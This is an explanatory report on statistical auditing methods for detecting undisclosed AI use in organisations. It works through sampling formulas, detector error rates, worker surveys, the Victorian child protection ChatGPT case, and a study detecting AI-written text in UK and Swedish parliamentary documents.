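# Statistical auditing methods for detecting undisclosed AI involvement in organisational decisions

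## What undisclosed AI involvement is and how an audit can look for it

Statistical auditing uses samples, comparisons and automated tests to draw conclusions about records too numerous to check one by one. Auditors developed these methods for invoices, payments and account balances, but they can also use them to test a manager's statement that staff do not use artificial intelligence (AI) for a particular task. Suppose the manager of a benefits office tells an auditor that caseworkers assess every claim without AI. The auditor has several thousand closed files and some computer logs with which to check whether this is true.

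AI involvement is undisclosed when AI contributed to a document or decision and the record omits this, although a rule, a promise or the reader's reasonable expectation called for disclosure. The closed files are the population, meaning all the items the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. A file with undisclosed AI involvement is a deviation, meaning an item that breaks the rule being tested.

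### Four ways the statement can be wrong

A caseworker may use a banned tool, for instance by pasting a claimant's letters into a public chatbot. Another may use an approved tool for an unapproved purpose. For example, the office may have licensed an assistant to summarise medical letters, but the caseworker asks it whether the claimant qualifies. An auditor who only compares the software on office computers with the approved list will find the chatbot but miss the misuse of the assistant.

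AI can also be introduced without any decision by the staff. For example, the supplier of the office's case-management software might add a feature that ranks claims by fraud risk and switch it on in a routine update. Caseworkers who work through the ranked queue may not know that AI produced it, and would then give an auditor honest but incorrect answers. Surveys have the same weakness. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), an analysis of generative AI in European workplaces, acknowledges that its survey question captures only the AI tools that workers notice and misses AI inside back-end processes.

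Other offices permit AI only if staff disclose it. A caseworker might break this rule by drafting a letter with the permitted tool and leaving out the required note. An audit of these offices also needs to define disclosure. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, separated those who disclose nothing, those who disclose when a client asks, and those who volunteer the information. The distinction matters because some contracts require contractors to disclose AI use only when asked, while others require them to volunteer it.

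Before opening the first file, the auditor has to decide which of these situations count as deviations. XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling* (2026), New Zealand's current edition of the international sampling standard, calls for a definition of deviation that covers all the relevant conditions and no others. All four situations are deviations if the statement under test is "no AI at all", but if the rule is a ban on public chatbots, a missing note about a permitted tool is not one.

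### Wording and influence

AI writing the text of a decision is also different from AI influencing the decision itself. For example, a caseworker might read the evidence, decide to refuse a claim and type a blunt paragraph of reasons, which a chatbot then rewrites in smoother prose. In another case at the same office, a chatbot might recommend refusal, and a caseworker who has barely read the evidence might rewrite the recommendation in their own words. A test for machine-like prose may flag the first file and will probably pass the second, although AI influenced only the second decision and that claimant has much stronger grounds for complaint.

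Both patterns are common enough to matter. In *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, 28% of 837 UK workers who use AI said they had used it to write or edit text such as reports, and 18% said they had used it to support planning or decision-making.

An auditor needs different evidence to tell whether AI worded a decision and whether it influenced the outcome. Text can carry traces of AI wording, but those traces do not reveal who reached the conclusion. Web logs record that a computer contacted an AI service at a certain minute. This establishes access but not how the AI was used, though a visit two minutes before a caseworker saved a decision suggests a possible link to that decision. Decision data (outcomes, the time each decision took, how often the official agreed with a tool) can provide evidence of influence but not of wording. Registers,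 in which organisations declare their AI systems, show what an organisation has disclosed. If a working system is missing from the register, the auditor has found a failure of disclosure but still needs other evidence of how the system affected any particular file.

False statements are more revealing. A reference to a nonexistent report suggests that AI text entered the document unchecked, and if the decision rests on that report, the reference is also evidence that AI influenced the decision. But this method mainly detects careless use. In the survey by the Policy Institute at King's College London, 18% of workers who use AI had encountered made-up sources, quotes or statistics in AI content they used, and 44% said they usually or always check the output. A file without false statements may therefore still contain a lot of AI text.

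### Three families of method

Audit sampling tests some of the items to draw a conclusion about all of them. Under the XRB standard, it counts as statistical only if the auditor selects items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the result. The auditor also sets a tolerable rate of deviation, which is the highest rate at which the control would still be acceptable. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator, PCAOB, gives 5% or less as a reasonable rate where the auditor wants to rely heavily on the control, and 10% or more where the auditor will also rely on other evidence. Those figures are for financial controls, and an office that bans AI outright might tolerate far less. The US standard also notes that sampling generally does not suit controls that leave no documentary evidence of their performance. A caseworker's independent thought is such a control. If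 the file looks the same whether or not a chatbot supplied the recommendation, sampling more files will not reveal the chatbot's involvement.

In analytical procedures, an auditor independently forms an expectation of what the recorded figures should be and investigates large differences. ISA 520 governs these procedures internationally, and AS 2305 governs them in the United States. If caseworkers each completed four assessments a week for three years and now complete nine, with the same staff and rules, the auditor asks why. The expectation usually needs a baseline of records from before the AI tools were available. This kind of test can detect influence that leaves no trace in any single file. However, it does not identify the affected files, and a new template or a run of easy claims could produce the same jump, so auditors combine it with sampling. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor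 testing account balances can use a smaller sample if other procedures directed at the same objective have already provided assurance.

Continuous auditing runs tests automatically and often on live records. The benefits office might compare each night's web traffic with a list of AI services, or each week's decision times with the previous year's. The computer can test every record and can catch growth in AI use that an annual sample would average out. However, repeating a test produces more false alarms. If a nightly test has a 1% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong, an office should expect two or three false alarms in 250 working days.

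Each family is open to two kinds of error, in different proportions. Sampling risk is the risk that the auditor reaches a different conclusion from a sample than the same test would have given on the whole population. A larger sample reduces it, and testing everything removes it. Non-sampling risk covers every other cause of a wrong conclusion, including an unsuitable test or an auditor's failure to recognise a deviation in an item they examine. The PCAOB standard notes that an auditor can test every transaction and still miss a misstatement. For example, confirming recorded debts cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded ones. Similarly, an auditor who checks only the AI uses that staff have declared cannot rely on that check to reveal undeclared ones.

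In audits for undisclosed AI, non-sampling risk is usually a larger concern than sampling risk, because nobody can reliably tell by reading a recommendation whether a person thought of it or retyped it from an AI system. Financial auditors, by contrast, can normally recognise a missing signature.

### Error rates in a population of 1,000 files

Four terms describe how well a test works. The figures below illustrate them with an invented set of 1,000 files, of which 50 contain undisclosed AI involvement and the rest involve no AI.

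| | Undisclosed AI involvement | No AI involvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the file | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Test passes the file | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of deviations in the population, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of deviations that the test flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of files without AI involvement that the test flags, here 19 out of 950, or 2%.

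Even with a false positive rate of only 2%, 19 of the 59 flagged files, almost a third, are wrongly flagged. This proportion rises as true deviations become rarer. With the same test and only 10 true deviations in 1,000 files, the auditor would expect 8 correct flags and about 20 wrong ones, so a flagged caseworker would probably have done nothing wrong.

Detection power is the probability that the audit as a whole reports a problem when a problem of a stated size exists. Suppose the auditor draws 60 of the 1,000 files at random, runs the test, and checks every flag against other evidence to remove false alarms. The test can detect 40 files in the population, and the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 92%. If sensitivity is instead 20%, perhaps because most caseworkers retype the chatbot's output, the test can detect only 10 files, and power falls to about 46% with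 the same sample size and number of deviations.

That calculation depends on the auditor checking the flags. With a 2% false positive rate, 60 innocent files produce at least one false flag about 70% of the time, so an auditor who reported a problem at the first flag would fail a clean office that often.

Under the XRB auditing standard, auditors are primarily concerned with the error of thinking that controls work better than they do, because it makes the audit less effective. The opposite error makes the audit less efficient, since the auditor does extra work, but that work ordinarily corrects the mistake. This reasoning suits a test of invoices better than an accusation of secret AI use, where the extra work may consist of questioning an employee who then has to prove they did not use AI.

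### How common hidden use is

Prevalence is the number in the table that an auditor is least likely to know. Most of the 2026 evidence comes from surveys, and companies with a commercial interest in the subject ran most of them.

The largest survey is by Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on adopting AI. TechRadar's *Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up* reported that it covered 25,000 UK workers and that nearly a third of generative AI users hid their use from their employer. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying* (Woollacott, 2026) gave figures of 63% for workers who had used generative AI for work and 31% for those who did so without their employer's knowledge. If the 31% is a share of users, as TechRadar reported, about one in five UK workers uses AI without their employer's knowledge.

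PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 1,250 office workers at large companies in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US. The polling firm Wakefield Research ran the survey for PagerDuty, which sells software for managing operations. Among respondents who had used AI for work, 66% had used AI that they believed company policy did not allow, although the headline suggests the figure covers all office professionals. Some employers evidently knew about this use, because 48% of the rule-breakers had faced formal consequences such as a warning. The more useful figure for an auditor is that 38% had shared AI-assisted work without disclosing the AI's help. The survey also found that 45% had used AI for work-related advice or help with decisions, which is the kind of use least likely to show in a document.

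*New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, from the workplace collaboration software company Atlassian, appears to find the opposite. Nearly 80% of 1,006 US knowledge workers described themselves as entirely open about AI with managers and colleagues. The results may be compatible, since a person can talk freely about using ChatGPT and still send out a report that doesn't mention it. Atlassian's accompanying experiment also suggests a possible motive for not disclosing AI use. It showed 961 workers the same email from the same imaginary colleague, and those who learned that AI had helped were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. Disclosure also made the colleague seem lazier, but this effect almost disappeared in workplaces that celebrate AI use.

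Employers seem to overestimate how well they understand their staff's use of AI. The Policy Institute at King's College London found that 88% of 506 UK employers were confident they understood it, while 42% of workers said their employer had given no clear guidance. DNSFilter, which sells web filtering, polled 400 IT and security staff in North America, and 46.1% said an employee had connected an unapproved AI tool to their organisation's systems, according to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI slipping past governance despite bigger budgets* (2026). DNSFilter's chief executive added that about one in seven organisations on its network connects to more than ten AI tools on a normal day, but fewer than one in 100 IT leaders believe this happens in theirs. That gap is wide, though the two figures may cover different organisations, and a connection shows only that a tool was accessed.

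Auditors may also use AI without disclosing it. ICAEW's *Artificial intelligence in audit work* (2026), from the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, reported that its monitoring reviews suggest very limited AI use in audit work. It also told reviewers to watch for unauthorised use by audit staff, which a review of files would tend to miss.

All the worker surveys depend on people admitting their AI use. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) noted that self-reported estimates of AI use differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. They asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use, and the figure for peers was about 30 points higher. KQED, a US public broadcaster, pointed out that students might be underreporting their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both. The bias could reverse at work.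 The interviewer in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* suggested that staff might overreport AI use to employers who want it, and Imas agreed that context matters.

A more basic difficulty in using any of these figures to plan an audit is that they measure the share of people, whereas the auditor needs the share of files. Suppose 38% of the benefits office's caseworkers hide AI help, and all caseworkers handle the same number of claims. If those who hide it do so in one file out of 50, the prevalence is 0.76%, but if they do so in every second file, it is 19%. At the lower rate, a random sample of 60 files would contain no affected files about 63% of the time.

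## A child protection department in Victoria: file review, web logs and sample size

In 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report for a court, and a lawyer noticed the odd wording. The worker's employer, the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, then read hundreds of case files and searched six months of web logs to find out how far the practice had spread. It found 100 suspect cases and nearly 900 staff who had visited the ChatGPT website. Neither number measures how many documents staff wrote with AI. A random sample of about 500 files would have been a better test of whether the practice was widespread, provided the department could check each suspicious file against other evidence.

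### How the court report came to light

When Victorian child protection staff think a child is unsafe at home, they can apply to the Children's Court for an order. The caseworker supports the application with a report on the risks to the child and the parents' capacity to provide care. Around September 2023, one caseworker used ChatGPT to draft such a report about a young child whose parents faced charges relating to sexual offences. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator, investigated and published its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* in September 2024.

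The caseworker's team manager reviewed and signed the report, which then went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers read it, thought the language unusual and the risk assessment inadequate, and suspected that the caseworker had used ChatGPT. In its worst passage, the report listed a doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed the parents' care, although an earlier part said the child's father had used the same doll for sexual purposes. The report also contained American spelling and some sentences that made no sense. The department withdrew it and filed a replacement. The errors did not change any decision about the child.

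The caseworker admitted in an interview with the department that they had used ChatGPT to save time and make their work look more professional. They said they had used it regularly for about a month, including for case notes, letters to clients and two other court reports. Colleagues said the team had known about it for three or four months, possibly longer, and that the caseworker had shown them how to use it by typing in clients' names. The caseworker denied entering personal information, but OVIC found on the balance of probabilities that they had. No one else on the team admitted using ChatGPT.

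Two people in the department read the report with some care, and only one noticed anything wrong. Two readers are far too few to estimate a reader's sensitivity, but the case shows that an experienced manager can miss even an extreme example. The interviews also provided an account of how long the practice had gone on, which could not be learned from reading.

The department had no specific rule about ChatGPT when the caseworker wrote the report. It issued its first guidance for all staff on 25 October 2023. An auditor could still count the report as a deviation, since a court can reasonably expect a caseworker's risk assessment to be the caseworker's own. It would be less clear whether to count a routine letter that ChatGPT had only tidied up.

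### The review of 796 cases

Senior child protection staff next reviewed all 796 cases that the caseworker's unit had handled within a 12-month period. They wanted to find closed cases that needed further action because of ChatGPT use or poor practice more generally. In 100 cases they found signs that someone might have used ChatGPT to draft court reports, case notes, case plans or risk assessments.

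The signs included sophisticated language, overly positive descriptions, inaccurate information, unusual terminology, nonsensical references and American spelling. Some are much stronger evidence than others. One extract that OVIC published refers to a parent's "unwavering dedication", and another describes a dirty house with "trash cans" and a "musty odor", where an Australian would normally write "bins" and "odour". But the extract meant to illustrate sophisticated language mostly reports that the parents communicate effectively and that the mother will deal with concerns promptly, which a competent social worker could have written without AI.

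Nobody measured how often these signs are wrong. The reviewers told OVIC that they often could not decide whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from the unit's generally weak practice, and different reviewers sometimes reached different conclusions. The true number of cases involving ChatGPT could therefore be well above or below the 100 they flagged. If the reviewers caught 60% of the cases that involved ChatGPT and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, then about 145 of the 796 cases involved ChatGPT (60% of 145 is 87, and 2% of the remaining 651 is 13, which makes 100). If they still caught 60% but wrongly flagged 10% of the others, only about 41 cases involved ChatGPT, and about 75 of the 100 flags were wrong.

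A false positive rate of 10% is plausible even for senior staff, because each case contains several documents and one suspicious document was enough to flag the case. If a case holds seven documents and a reviewer wrongly flags 2% of documents, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. A unit that had never used ChatGPT would then produce about 105 flagged cases out of 796. The real unit had certainly used it, so at least some of the 100 flags are probably right, but the count alone is weak evidence of how many are.

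The result also cannot be projected to the rest of the department. The reviewers read all of the unit's cases for the period, so there was no sampling risk within the unit. But the department chose the unit because it already knew of a ChatGPT user there, who had demonstrated the tool to colleagues. For a conclusion about the whole department, the 796 cases are closer to a sample of one unit than to a sample of 796 cases. Other units were probably less affected, but nobody checked, and one of them could have been more affected.

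The review's targeted selection was still reasonable, because it suits an organisation that wants to find and repair damage. If a worker has written misleading risk assessments about children, the department should read that worker's other cases first. A random sample of the whole department's cases would have been a poor way to find them.

### What the web logs showed

The department also searched its logs for July to December 2023. Nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees, almost 13%, had opened the ChatGPT website on a department device. The logs covered the whole department, and using them didn't require judging anyone's writing. But they showed only who had accessed the site. OVIC explained that only the user can see what they typed and how ChatGPT answered, through their own ChatGPT account.

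The 13% overstates undisclosed AI involvement in some respects. Some visitors were probably curious. In October 2023, 550 staff attended a lunchtime session on AI and phishing, and the guidance issued that month discussed ChatGPT and allowed some uses of it, so the department may itself have prompted some of the visits. An employee who asked for help with an Outlook macro also counts the same as one who pasted in a child's risk assessment.

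The count from the logs is too low in other respects. The logs don't cover personal phones or home computers, and a search for visits to ChatGPT misses other chatbots and the assistants built into software that staff already use, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. There is no reason to expect the overcount and the undercount to cancel out. Like the surveys of workers, the logs count people rather than files.

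To fill the gap, the department's chief information officer emailed the nearly 900 visitors in April 2024 and invited examples of "constructive and safe use" of generative AI. Ten replied, about 1%, and mentioned uses such as translation, study and document writing. Anyone who had pasted client notes into ChatGPT had a reason not to answer a question about safe use. OVIC concluded that the department did not know the nature, extent or appropriateness of its staff's ChatGPT use. The department would have learned more by interviewing 60 randomly chosen visitors than by emailing them all, even if some of the 60 had lied.

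### What the regulator ordered and what has happened since

OVIC found that the department had failed to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure, and in September 2024 it served a compliance notice with six required actions. The department had to tell child protection staff not to use public AI text tools for work. It had to block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly, regularly look for similar new tools to block, and stop these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. It also had to notify OVIC as it completed each step and send four reports on how well the measures worked, the last due on 3 September 2026. The notice covered only child protection staff, and the list of blocked tools left out AI features in common search engines.

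Blocking probably reduces casual use, but it also weakens the logs as evidence. If visits to ChatGPT fall to zero, staff may have stopped using AI or may be using it on their phones, and the logs look the same either way. A report on whether the blocks work therefore needs some evidence from the files.

No such evidence is public. OVIC's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) recounts the case and the notice but gives no result for the blocks, although the first of the four reports was due in March 2025. The Integrity and Oversight Committee's *Performance of the Victorian Integrity Agencies 2023/24 and 2024/25* (2026), a transcript of a parliamentary hearing with OVIC, does not mention the case. The information commissioner told the committee that OVIC now relies more on preliminary inquiries, which are quicker than full investigations, so accounts as detailed as this one may become rarer. The notice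 required the blocks only until 5 November 2026.

The problem seems to extend well beyond one department. *IOC*, OVIC's written answers to the same committee in 2026, refers to a 2024 response on behalf of the whole Victorian government. According to that response, public bodies generally knew about AI use in specific projects but knew much less about how individual staff used it. Organisations have also reported to OVIC that staff entered personal information into public tools.

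The department accepted that it had breached the privacy principles, but it called the court report an isolated incident and said that generative AI use was "not prolific". The first claim is hard to reconcile with the caseworker's admission that they had used ChatGPT for two other court reports. Neither the department nor OVIC collected evidence that could show whether the practice was common outside that team.

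### How many files a random sample needs

Discovery sampling is the standard way to test a claim like the department's. The auditor picks a deviation rate that would matter, say 1% of files, and draws a random sample large enough to very probably contain at least one deviation if the true rate were that high.

The sample size follows from one line of probability. Call the rate p. A file drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p. If the department has many files, each draw is practically independent of the others, so the chance that all n files in the sample are clean is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the auditor wants that chance to be no more than 5%:

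(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At a rate of 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 files. At 1%, it is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the auditor needs 299. Dividing 3 by the rate gives approximate sample sizes of 60 and 300.

The number of files a department holds hardly affects the sample size an auditor needs, unless that number is small. A sample of 299 works about as well for a million files as for 20,000. In a small population, a smaller sample is enough because each clean file drawn noticeably increases the share of any deviations among the files that remain. If 8 of the unit's 796 cases (about 1%) had involved ChatGPT, a random sample of 248 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

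If the auditor reads 299 files and finds no AI text, they can conclude that a rate of 1% or more would probably have shown up, but not that the rate is zero. If one file contains AI text, the auditor has disproved the claim that nobody uses AI but has only a rough idea of the rate, which could plausibly be as high as 1.6%. Measuring the rate requires a larger sample.

The formula can also be used in reverse to show how little a small sample proves. OVIC asked the department for a sample of the suspicious documents and received nine, which it thought suggested that staff had used ChatGPT for more than the one court report. Even if the department had picked the nine at random from a long list of flagged documents, and OVIC had somehow confirmed every one, up to 28% of the list could still have been false alarms. At that rate, a sample of nine would contain no false alarms about 5% of the time.

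### When the reader misses things

The figure of 299 assumes a reader who recognises AI text every time. If 1% of files contain AI text and the reader recognises only 60% of those, the chance that the reader correctly flags a randomly drawn file is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. Using 0.006 for p in the formula raises the required sample to 498 files.

The 60% detection rate is only an illustration, since nobody tested the Victorian reviewers. If they catch 20%, the required sample grows to 1,497. A larger sample can make up for reviewers who miss AI text at random, but it cannot help them detect a chatbot's recommendation that a caseworker has rewritten in their own words. A sample in which reviewers find no AI use therefore supports a conclusion only about the kinds of AI use they can recognise.

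### When nobody can check the flags

Readers also flag clean files. Suppose the reader wrongly flags 2% of them. In a sample of 498 files from a department where 1% contain AI text, the reader will flag about 13, about 3 correctly and 10 wrongly. If the department can investigate those 13 and find out which contain AI text, 498 files are still enough, though the false flags will take some staff time and lead to some awkward conversations.

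If the auditor cannot confirm whether AI was used in a flagged file, a flag no longer proves anything, because a department that used no AI would also produce about 10 flags in 498 files. The auditor can only count the flags and judge whether there are too many to be explained by chance. A count of 13 cannot be reliably distinguished from 10, since chance alone easily moves a count of that size by three in either direction.

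To tell them apart reliably, the auditor needs a much larger sample. A clean department has a flag rate of p₀ = 0.02. A department with AI text in 1% of its files has a flag rate of p₁ = 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0258. The auditor wants no more than a 5% chance of accusing a clean department and no more than a 5% chance of missing the other one. On the normal curve, 5% of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, and another 5% lie that far below it. The sample has to be large enough for the two expected counts to stand 1.645 standard deviations of each apart, which gives:

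n = [1.645 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The two square roots are 0.140 and 0.1585. Their sum times 1.645 is 0.491, and dividing by the difference of 0.0058 gives 84.7. Squaring that gives a sample size of a little under 7,200 files. In 7,200 files, a clean department would produce about 144 flags and would exceed 163 only about one time in 20. The other department would produce about 186 and would rarely fall as low as 163.

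| True share of files with AI text | Reader catches all | Reader catches 60% | Reader catches 20% | Reader catches 60%, wrongly flags 2%, and nobody can check the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 | 299 | about 410 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 1,497 | about 7,200 |

The middle columns assume that inquiry clears every false flag. At an hour per file, one reader would need about three months for 498 files and about four years for 7,200. The gap between the two sample sizes widens as AI use becomes rarer. If the true share is 0.5%, the sample with checked flags doubles to about 1,000, but the sample with unchecked flags nearly quadruples to about 27,000, because its size is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference between the two flag rates, and that difference shrinks with the true share.

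Even 7,200 is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the auditor knows the 2% false positive rate exactly. The department could have estimated this rate by giving reviewers some files from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, without telling them which files were old. Almost any flag on an old file would be a false alarm. But if the auditor has to compare equal numbers of recent and old files, each set needs about 14,400 files. And if the auditor believes that the false positive rate is 2% when it is really 2.58%, a department with no AI text will look the same as one with AI text in 1% of its files. Reviewing more files won't correct this error, and will make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

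Checking a flag is usually a much better use of an hour than reading another file. The Victorian department resolved one flag, on the original court report, with the help of the caseworker's admission, the colleagues' accounts and the contradiction about the doll. For the 100 cases, it concluded only that ChatGPT may have been involved. It could have compared the time of each document with the author's visits to ChatGPT, looked at earlier drafts, and asked authors to explain particular passages or show their ChatGPT history. These checks work best soon after the event. The caseworker resigned, which limited what the department could ask.

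Asking authors whether they used AI also produces errors. If half of the correctly flagged authors deny it and no other evidence contradicts them, an audit whose reader catches 60% of AI use will confirm only 30%. The sample then has to grow from 498 to 998, which is still far fewer than 7,200.

### When to sample some files more heavily

The department had a list of nearly 900 people who had visited ChatGPT, and their files were surely more likely to contain AI text than other people's. A purely random sample does not use this information. An auditor can use it by stratifying, which means dividing the files into groups by risk and drawing a separate random sample from each.

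Suppose the people on the list write 13% of the files, and 6% of their files contain AI text, compared with 0.25% of everyone else's. The overall rate is then about 1%. If the reader misses nothing, 49 random files from the people on the list give the same 95% chance of finding a deviation as 299 from the whole department. The sample can be this much smaller because the people on the list have a much higher rate. If both groups had a rate of 1%, the auditor would need 299 files from the list alone, and would probably find nothing in 49.

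The auditor still has to sample the other group, because it includes everyone who used ChatGPT only on a personal phone. Suppose the auditor finds 5 deviations in 80 files from people on the list and 1 in 200 files from everyone else. Pooling the samples gives 6 in 280, or 2.1%, which is too high because the auditor read a larger share of the risky files. Weighting each group by its share of all files gives 0.13 × 6.25% + 0.87 × 0.5%, or about 1.25%.

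Stratifying is worthwhile when the auditor can sort every file into a group before drawing the sample and has good reason to think the rates differ between groups. It also makes sense when some mistakes do far more harm than others, even if they are no more common. A misleading court report can leave a child in danger, so the department might tolerate AI text in 1% of case notes but in no more than 0.1% of court reports. Testing for 0.1% takes a sample of 2,995 court reports, even if the reader makes no errors. Having a lawyer read every report before it goes to court would then be more sensible than sampling reports afterwards.

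## Parliamentary and government texts: working with a detector that makes mistakes

Unlike the Victorian department, two studies of government texts from 2026 also ran their detection software on texts from before ChatGPT to see how many false flags to expect. Even after allowing for false flags, the UK Parliament's written statements show a clear sign of undisclosed AI use in 2026. In 2023, about half of the detector's flags were probably false.

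### How the parliamentary detector works

*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) examines the written statements UK ministers use to announce policies and decisions to Parliament, and the motions members of Sweden's parliament use to propose measures. The researchers collected 9,475 UK statements and kept about 21,000 Swedish motions, dated from 2014 to April 2026.

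The researchers treated texts from 2014 to 2020 (to mid-2021 in Sweden) as human-written. They sampled 1,400 of these in each language and had Gemini, Google's AI model, summarise each one, then write a full text from the summary in a new session. For the UK, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini produced half of the AI texts instead. The AI texts therefore resemble what an aide would get by giving a chatbot a few key points and asking for a draft. They include none that a person drafted and a chatbot polished, so it is unknown how well the detector catches that kind of text.

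The detector gives a weight to every word and every pair of neighbouring words. Each starting weight is the count in AI texts minus the count in human texts, divided by the sum of the two counts. A word that appears 30 times in AI texts and 10 times in human texts starts at (30 − 10) / 40 = 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. To classify a new text, the detector adds up the weights of the text's words and pairs, plus a constant, and labels the text AI-generated if the total is zero or more.

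Human authors tended to write "UK" where the AI models wrote "United Kingdom". One AI-written paragraph scored 13.6. When the researchers changed "United Kingdom" to "UK", the score fell to 8.8, and when they also replaced six other words with synonyms, it fell to 2.9, which still counts as AI. But when they asked Gemini to make the paragraph sound more human, it produced a version that scored just below zero.

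An auditor can use the weights to show an employee exactly which words produced a flag, which most commercial detectors do not allow. An employee who has always written "United Kingdom" can then learn why the detector flagged the letter, but this does not help them prove who wrote it.

The detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human-written UK paragraphs kept out of its training and 4.3% of the Swedish ones. These errors add up, as they do in the Victorian cases that held several documents. If the errors are independent, a human-written UK statement with six paragraphs has about a 32% chance of at least one false flag. When the researchers searched recent texts for AI paragraphs, they therefore ignored any paragraph that scored within 5 points of zero for the UK or 7 for Sweden.

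### What the detector found

When the detector scored each document as a whole, it flagged 0.13% of UK statements in 2021 and 2.1% in the first four months of 2026. In Sweden, the rate rose from 0.03% in the 2021–22 session to 6.5% in 2025–26. Counting every document with at least one flagged paragraph gave higher rates over the same periods, rising from 2.35% to 15.45% in the UK and from 0.99% to 9.43% in Sweden.

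The UK result for whole statements is weaker than the percentages suggest, because it rests on very few flags. The published rates imply that the detector flagged one statement a year from 2021 to 2023, two a year in 2024 and 2025, and seven out of about 330 in 2026. The true flag rate for 2026 could plausibly be from 1% to 4%. The results for paragraphs rest on more flags (about 51 in 2026), and the flag rate rises every year.

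Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for words such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model", read every match, and found no disclosure of AI use. They call this an egregious violation of official guidelines, although they acknowledge that none is binding. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents, and a UK government framework advises officials to do the same where possible. Given that advice, an auditor could reasonably count a statement drafted by a chatbot as a deviation. The case is weaker if AI wrote only one paragraph, particularly as readers already know that aides help to write such texts.

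### From flag rate to prevalence

As the 100 flagged cases in Victoria showed, a count of flags can be well above or below the true number of deviations. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct it. Let P be the prevalence, S the sensitivity, F the false positive rate and R the share of documents flagged. The flagged documents consist of the deviations that the detector catches and the clean documents that it wrongly flags:

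R = P × S + (1 − P) × F

Moving F to the left-hand side gives R − F = P × (S − F), and therefore:

P = (R − F) / (S − F)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

For the UK, the 2021 flag rate of 2.35% can serve as F, since ministers' staff were very unlikely to be using AI then. The detector's sensitivity on real statements, S, is unknown. If the detector misses nothing, S is 1, and the prevalence in 2026 is (0.1545 − 0.0235) / (1 − 0.0235), or about 13%. This is the lowest prevalence that fits the flag rate. If the detector catches only 60% of the statements with AI paragraphs, the same calculation gives 23%.

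The share of flags that are false is (1 − P) × F / R. For 2026 this is 0.866 × 0.0235 / 0.1545, or about 13%. The share hardly depends on the detector's sensitivity and would be 12% if the sensitivity were only 60%.

| UK statements | At least one paragraph flagged | Estimated prevalence | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.44% | 2.1% | 52% |
| 2024 | 6.09% | 3.8% | 37% |
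| 2025 | 8.09% | 5.9% | 27% |
| 2026 (to 29 April) | 15.45% | 13.4% | 13% |

These figures assume a false positive rate of 2.35% and no missed AI text.

### Why the detector is usable in 2026 but not in 2023

The detector produces a little over two false flags per 100 statements in any year. In 2023 it also produced about two correct flags per 100, so about half the flagged statements an official investigated would have been false flags. In 2026 it produced about 13 correct flags for the same two false ones, because there was more AI text to find and not because the detector had improved.

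When AI text is rare, the estimate also depends heavily on the exact false positive rate. The detector flagged 3.51% of statements in 2022, and almost all of these were false flags too, because ChatGPT did not appear until 30 November that year. The difference from 2021 is about nine statements and may be chance. But if 3.51% is the better estimate of the false positive rate, estimated prevalence in 2023 falls from 2.1% to 1.0%, and 78% of that year's flags are false. For 2026, estimated prevalence falls only from 13.4% to 12.4%, and the share of false flags rises from 13% to 20%.

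The false positive rate could also have changed since 2021. The UK changed government in July 2024, and the new ministers' staff may write in a style that the detector flags more often. This is hard to check because few of those ministers had made written statements before ChatGPT was released. An ordinary organisation has the same problem when it adopts a new letter template or replaces most of a team. A rise in the false positive rate would matter much less to the Swedish result from the whole-document method, because the flag rate in 2025–26 was about 200 times the rate in 2021–22.

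Changes in sensitivity can also distort the trend. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 AI models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts and trained detectors on the results. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-4, a model from 2023. Some detectors trained on older models failed just as badly on newer ones. The researchers found similar failures with a detector based on word frequencies, which is roughly how the parliamentary detector works.

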